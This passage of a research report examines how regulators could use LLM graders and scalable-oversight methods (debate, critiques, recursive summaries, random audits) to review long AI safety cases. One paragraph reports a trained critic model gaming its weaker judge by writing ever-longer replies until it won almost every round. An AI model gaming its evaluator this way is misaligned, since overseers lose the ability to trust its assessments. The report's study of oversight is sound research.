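The less accurate grader makes the estimate slightly worse than using no grader at all, although its informedness is about 0.63. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving less weight to predictions from a poor grader. With this change, the number of expert labels needed falls by roughly R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the expert verdicts, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). That means about 62% fewer labels with the first grader and 30% fewer with the second. The original method saved between 15% and 60% of labels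 in the six applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues report, including galaxy counts and deforestation.

Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction that uses the two error rates. In the terms used here:

true share flawed = (share the grader faults − false alarm rate) ÷ informedness

If the grader from the 60-error example faults 27% of sections, the estimate is (0.27 − 0.15) ÷ 0.60 = 20%. A weak grader makes the estimate unstable because the divisor, its informedness, is small. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on people's choices between chatbot answers. For every model, experts' time would have been better spent estimating the average directly. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough to help.

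Either correction would show roughly how many sections are flawed, but not which ones. That would help a regulator judge whether a company's safety cases are getting better, but it would help much less in deciding whether to accept a particular case.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

For individual verdicts, a regulator can let the grader decide only when it is confident and send everything else to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the level of confidence so that the verdicts the grader keeps meet a stated standard:

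1. People judge a sample of items, and the grader gives each one a verdict and a confidence score.
2. Starting with only the most confident verdicts, the testers count how often the grader disagrees with people.
3. They work out the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. They lower the confidence threshold step by step, and stop before that rate exceeds the limit they have set.

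The third step matters because a small sample can overstate how often the grader agrees with people. When the target was 85% agreement on chatbot answers, choosing the threshold by GPT-4's observed agreement alone met the target in only 54% of 1,000 trials. The full method met it in 91%, in line with the 90% it was designed for. It kept 63% of the comparisons and abstained on the rest. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

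Asking a model how confident it is doesn't work well, because models overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead gave the model examples of different people's choices, had it simulate five people judging each item, and used the agreement among the five as the confidence score. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy. The method abstained on items that people also found harder, where human agreement averaged 82%, compared with 90% on the rest.

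A separate system can also estimate how reliable a grader will be. *Who Judges the Judge?*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the bank Wells Fargo, describes Jury-on-Demand, which predicts how reliable each of ten models will be on a particular text from its length, vocabulary, complexity and topic. It then averages the scores of the models predicted to be most reliable. When the task was to judge whether answers stuck to their sources, its rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts', compared with 0.63 for the best single model and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten.

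All three models that Li and colleagues plotted did worse on longer answers, and so did the jury. Li and colleagues suggest that length was partly a sign of a harder question. Most short answers were either fully supported or not supported at all, while more of the long ones were partly supported, and those are harder to score. A safety case is likely to contain many partly supported claims.

A grading system could also use simpler rules to send a document to a person, such as when the grader quotes text that isn't in the document, gives different verdicts on repeated readings, or grades a document longer than any tested. These rules don't catch errors that the grader makes confidently and consistently, so people also need to check some of the accepted documents.

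### When the test documents are too short

All of these methods apply a result from one set of documents to another. Their guarantees don't hold if someone calibrates a grader on five-page documents, because experts can judge those in an hour, and then uses it on 500-page ones.

| Method | What must stay the same | If real cases have fewer flaws | If the grader gets worse with length |
|---|---|---|---|
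| Prediction-powered inference | the average gap between grader and expert | can fail | can fail |
| Correction by error rates | the catch rate and false alarm rate | holds | fails |
| Confidence threshold | how often the grader is right when it is confident | can fail | can fail |

Using a grader's short-document error rates to correct its results on full-length documents can produce a large error. Suppose a grader faults 27% of sections in full-length documents. On short documents, it catches 75% of flawed sections and wrongly faults 15% of sound ones, but on full-length documents it catches 60% and wrongly faults 25%. The short-document rates give an estimate that 20% of sections are flawed, while the correct rates give about 6%.

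A grader's rates can change this much even when length doesn't. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Its informedness was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Applying the rates measured on one model's answers to both models can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

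Jung and colleagues did test one change of conditions by setting the thresholds with answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, which is encouraging, but the new answers were the same kind of text. Confidence may be especially unreliable when length changes, since irrelevant text made Qwen3-32B more confident in its own partial solutions. A predictor like Jury-on-Demand's can't account for this problem either, because it uses decision trees, which treat any text longer than their training examples as about as long as the longest of them. In Jury-on-Demand's own tests on new subjects, only some of what the predictor had learned carried over.

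The more recent *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which puts statistical ranges around judges' scores, calls how to handle changed conditions an open question. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites a finding that such statistical guarantees fail on changed data unless someone verifies them again. Its method sets a separate threshold for each known kind of input and a cautious one for anything unfamiliar.

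Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for some changes in the data by giving more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new data. In one test, the labelled and unlabelled groups had different proportions of men and women, so they reweighted the examples by sex. They could do this because the labelled group contained both men and women. Reweighting can't make a sample of five-page documents represent 500-page documents, because the sample contains none of that length.

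The regulator therefore needs experts to judge full-length cases, which takes a lot of their time. To show with 95% confidence that a grader disagrees with experts on at most 5% of whole cases, it would need 59 cases with no disagreements. The outside review of Google DeepMind's much shorter safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, 59 reviews would take one person nearly 20 years.

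Narrower questions take less expert time. The testers can give the grader the full 333,000 tokens and ask whether one piece of evidence supports one claim, which an expert can settle by reading a few pages. A few hundred such questions, spread over several real cases, would show how the grader performs on that task at that length. Even then, a guarantee covers only agreement with the experts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against reading its own guarantees as certificates of correctness, and *CS-WCP* (2026), which gives a set of possible verdicts instead of one, advises treating a large set as an abstention. Until somebody has run such tests on whole cases, a regulator should leave the final "accept" to people.

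## How people can check a verdict without reading the whole document

Leaving the final "accept" to people helps only if they can tell whether the grader's verdict is right. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to read a 500-page safety case of about 250,000 words, and more than 13 working weeks to read the roughly 8 million words of evidence. Most reviewers will have to judge the verdict from something shorter, such as a summary, a few quotations, a list of alleged flaws or a sample of sections, any of which may omit the passage that matters.

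### Summaries judged against summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get feedback on book summaries from people who had not read the books. They used GPT-3, which accepted only 2,048 tokens. Software cut each book into about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of ten to 13 summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. Some model graders read long documents this way, but here the method also made each judgement small enough for a person to make without having read the book.

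People judged each summary only against the text it summarized, either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries. When the text was a passage of the book, they took about two and a half minutes to read it and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average.

To judge the final summaries, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books and rate its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from one level to the next.

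People who see only one level can't catch some of these errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Anyone who compared this summary with the one above it would find a proposal in both. If the lowest summary of the air traffic test report omits the date of the recordings, every summary above it can be faithful to its input and still support the wrong verdict.

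The method also saves less time on a single document than these figures suggest. A 333,000-token safety case would have about 555 pieces at the lowest level, and reading them all at the same pace would take about 23 hours. People in the study saved time by judging only some of the summaries, and training carried their feedback over to the rest. A reviewer of one safety case would have to choose a few branches to check and trust the others.

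Current models can read a whole book, so a reviewer could ask one to find the source of any sentence in a summary. Ou and Lapata's 2025 work on book-length texts suggests that access to the source makes summaries more faithful, but it doesn't show whether people can judge a summary from the lower-level summaries it was built from.

### Debates about a story the judge can't see

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had human judges answer questions about science fiction stories without being able to read them. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the full story, argued for different answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched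 the text exactly. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | Debate | Single adviser | Neither | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% | about 89% |
| Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% | 93% |

People who judged from a debate did about as well as readers of the full story. That comparison is rough, because the 89% comes from an earlier study and the 60% from a separate batch of questions. People also had a good sense of when they were right. They gave 65% of their debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct.

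The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. The safety case is nearly 50 times longer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models as judges and several kinds of hidden text, including stories of about 5,000 tokens. All but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser or no help, but every judge did best when it read the text directly.

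The single adviser in these studies is a weak comparison for debate, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 88% of the questions about hidden texts. In those cases, judges were more accurate with the adviser than with a debate. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it, which matters to a regulator.

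More recent work supports using debate to help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser did not improve it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a gain of 6.9% with debate and mixed results with one adviser.

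Newer results are less encouraging for weaker models as judges. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

These newer results don't extend the method to longer documents. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most about 600 words and no hidden source. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) hid the source from the judge but took its questions from QuALITY, the collection of short texts Khan and colleagues also used.

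### What a verified quotation proves

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the document, but not that the rest of the document is consistent with it. Suppose the grader quotes the test report's finding that the software gave at least two minutes' warning in all 10,000 encounters. The quotation is genuine, but a change note 300 pages later withdraws the test because the engineers had set a clock wrongly. A reviewer who sees only the quoted passage has no reason to doubt it, and someone would have to search the whole document to rule out such a note.

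In a debate, the opponent is responsible for finding the change note. It has the full document and a reason to look, and one verified quotation from the note is enough to refute the claim. The reviewer then reads two short passages instead of 500 pages.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove how little a judge might need to read in an idealised debate. One debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, the judge has to read at most

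log₂ s + 3 bits

For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always finds the wrong step if there is one.

A real opponent has to find the change note in the same long text that the grader may have read badly. Debaters miss evidence even in short stories. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly. Skilled human debaters also miss evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their debaters from a university debate team and used stories averaging 6,300 tokens. Judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with a single adviser. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

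Quotations of the same length also cover a smaller share of a longer document. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters together could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story in each round. The same number of characters would be about 0.03% of the safety case, so the choice of passages would matter far more.

If the opponent finds the decisive passage half the time, and the reviewer then recognizes its importance nine times out of ten, the debate catches only 45% of such flaws. When the opponent finds nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the case is sound or the opponent missed the decisive passage. A second opponent based on the same model may miss it too. Before relying on a debate, a regulator should plant contradictions in full-length cases and measure how often the opponent finds them.

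### Critiques that point to flaws

In a critique, which is simpler than a debate, a model lists possible flaws and a person checks each one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including flaws the writers had inserted to mislead them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead the people using them. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

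*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that critics helped models judge answers to programming and logic problems in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. With a critic, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when the judge saw only the output of the model that wrote the answer. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

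These conditions are tentative because they are based on only five pairs, and the judge could see the whole problem. They suggest that a reviewer needs the passages behind each alleged flaw and enough time to read them.

A critic can also learn to win by writing more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost all problems. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer in training with a critic than alone. The researchers acknowledge that a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point.

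Critiques of scientific papers are closer to safety case review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected 45 scientists' assessments of AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer noticed a physiologically impossible heart rate, which came from numbers reported in the wrong order. Another was the only reviewer to question a paper that claimed "no passivation", meaning no protective layer, but also described a protective coating. These examples show that AI critiques can find contradictions in real documents, but they don't establish how often this happens.

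*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Participants said that the AI reviews caught technical errors human reviewers had overlooked. They also complained that the AI misread papers and wrote long, nitpicking reviews that made extra work for authors and other reviewers. A 500-page case is many times longer than a conference paper, so an AI review of one would probably raise far more pointless objections.

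A critique can only direct people to flaws the critic found. If people see a short list, they may conclude that the rest of the document is sound. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to give useful help to people who have the output of an AI system that, like a good grader, is right most of the time.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the person reads sections chosen by chance, whereas with summaries, debates and critiques, a model chooses what the person sees. For example, a regulator can divide a safety case into sections, draw some at random, and have an expert read those in full and compare their conclusions with the grader's verdicts.

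Choosing sections at random for an expert to read removes the model's influence over the sample, but a small sample easily misses a rare flaw. Suppose a document has 100 sections of five pages each and the expert reads ten. If one section is flawed, the expert has a 10% chance of reading it, so the audit misses the flaw 90% of the time even if the expert never overlooks anything. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the expert would have to read 95 sections.

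The odds improve when more sections are flawed:

| Flawed sections out of 100 | Chance that an audit of ten misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 10% |

Finding no flaws in ten sections is weak evidence about a single document. Even if 24 of 100 sections were flawed, a random check of ten would still find none of them about 5.5% of the time.

Contradictions between distant sections are even harder to catch. The chance that both halves of a contradiction are in the sample is 10/100 × 9/99, or less than 1%. The expert might recognise the problem from one half, but only if they already know what the other section says.

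Audits are much better at estimating how often a grader is wrong across many cases. Suppose experts read 500 randomly chosen sections that the grader had accepted, ten from each of 50 cases, and find flaws in 15. An estimated 3% of accepted sections then have a flaw, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9% if the sections are independent. Flaws probably cluster in badly written cases, so the uncertainty is larger than this. Repeating the audit every year would show whether the grader was getting worse, for example after a model change or as developers learned to tailor their documents to it.

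The estimate covers only flaws an expert can recognise within one section. A regulator could widen it by randomly selecting claims instead of sections. For each claim, the expert would read all the evidence the case cites for it, however far apart the passages are. The expert could still miss a flaw like the one involving the helicopter base, which the developer never cited for the claim about warning times.
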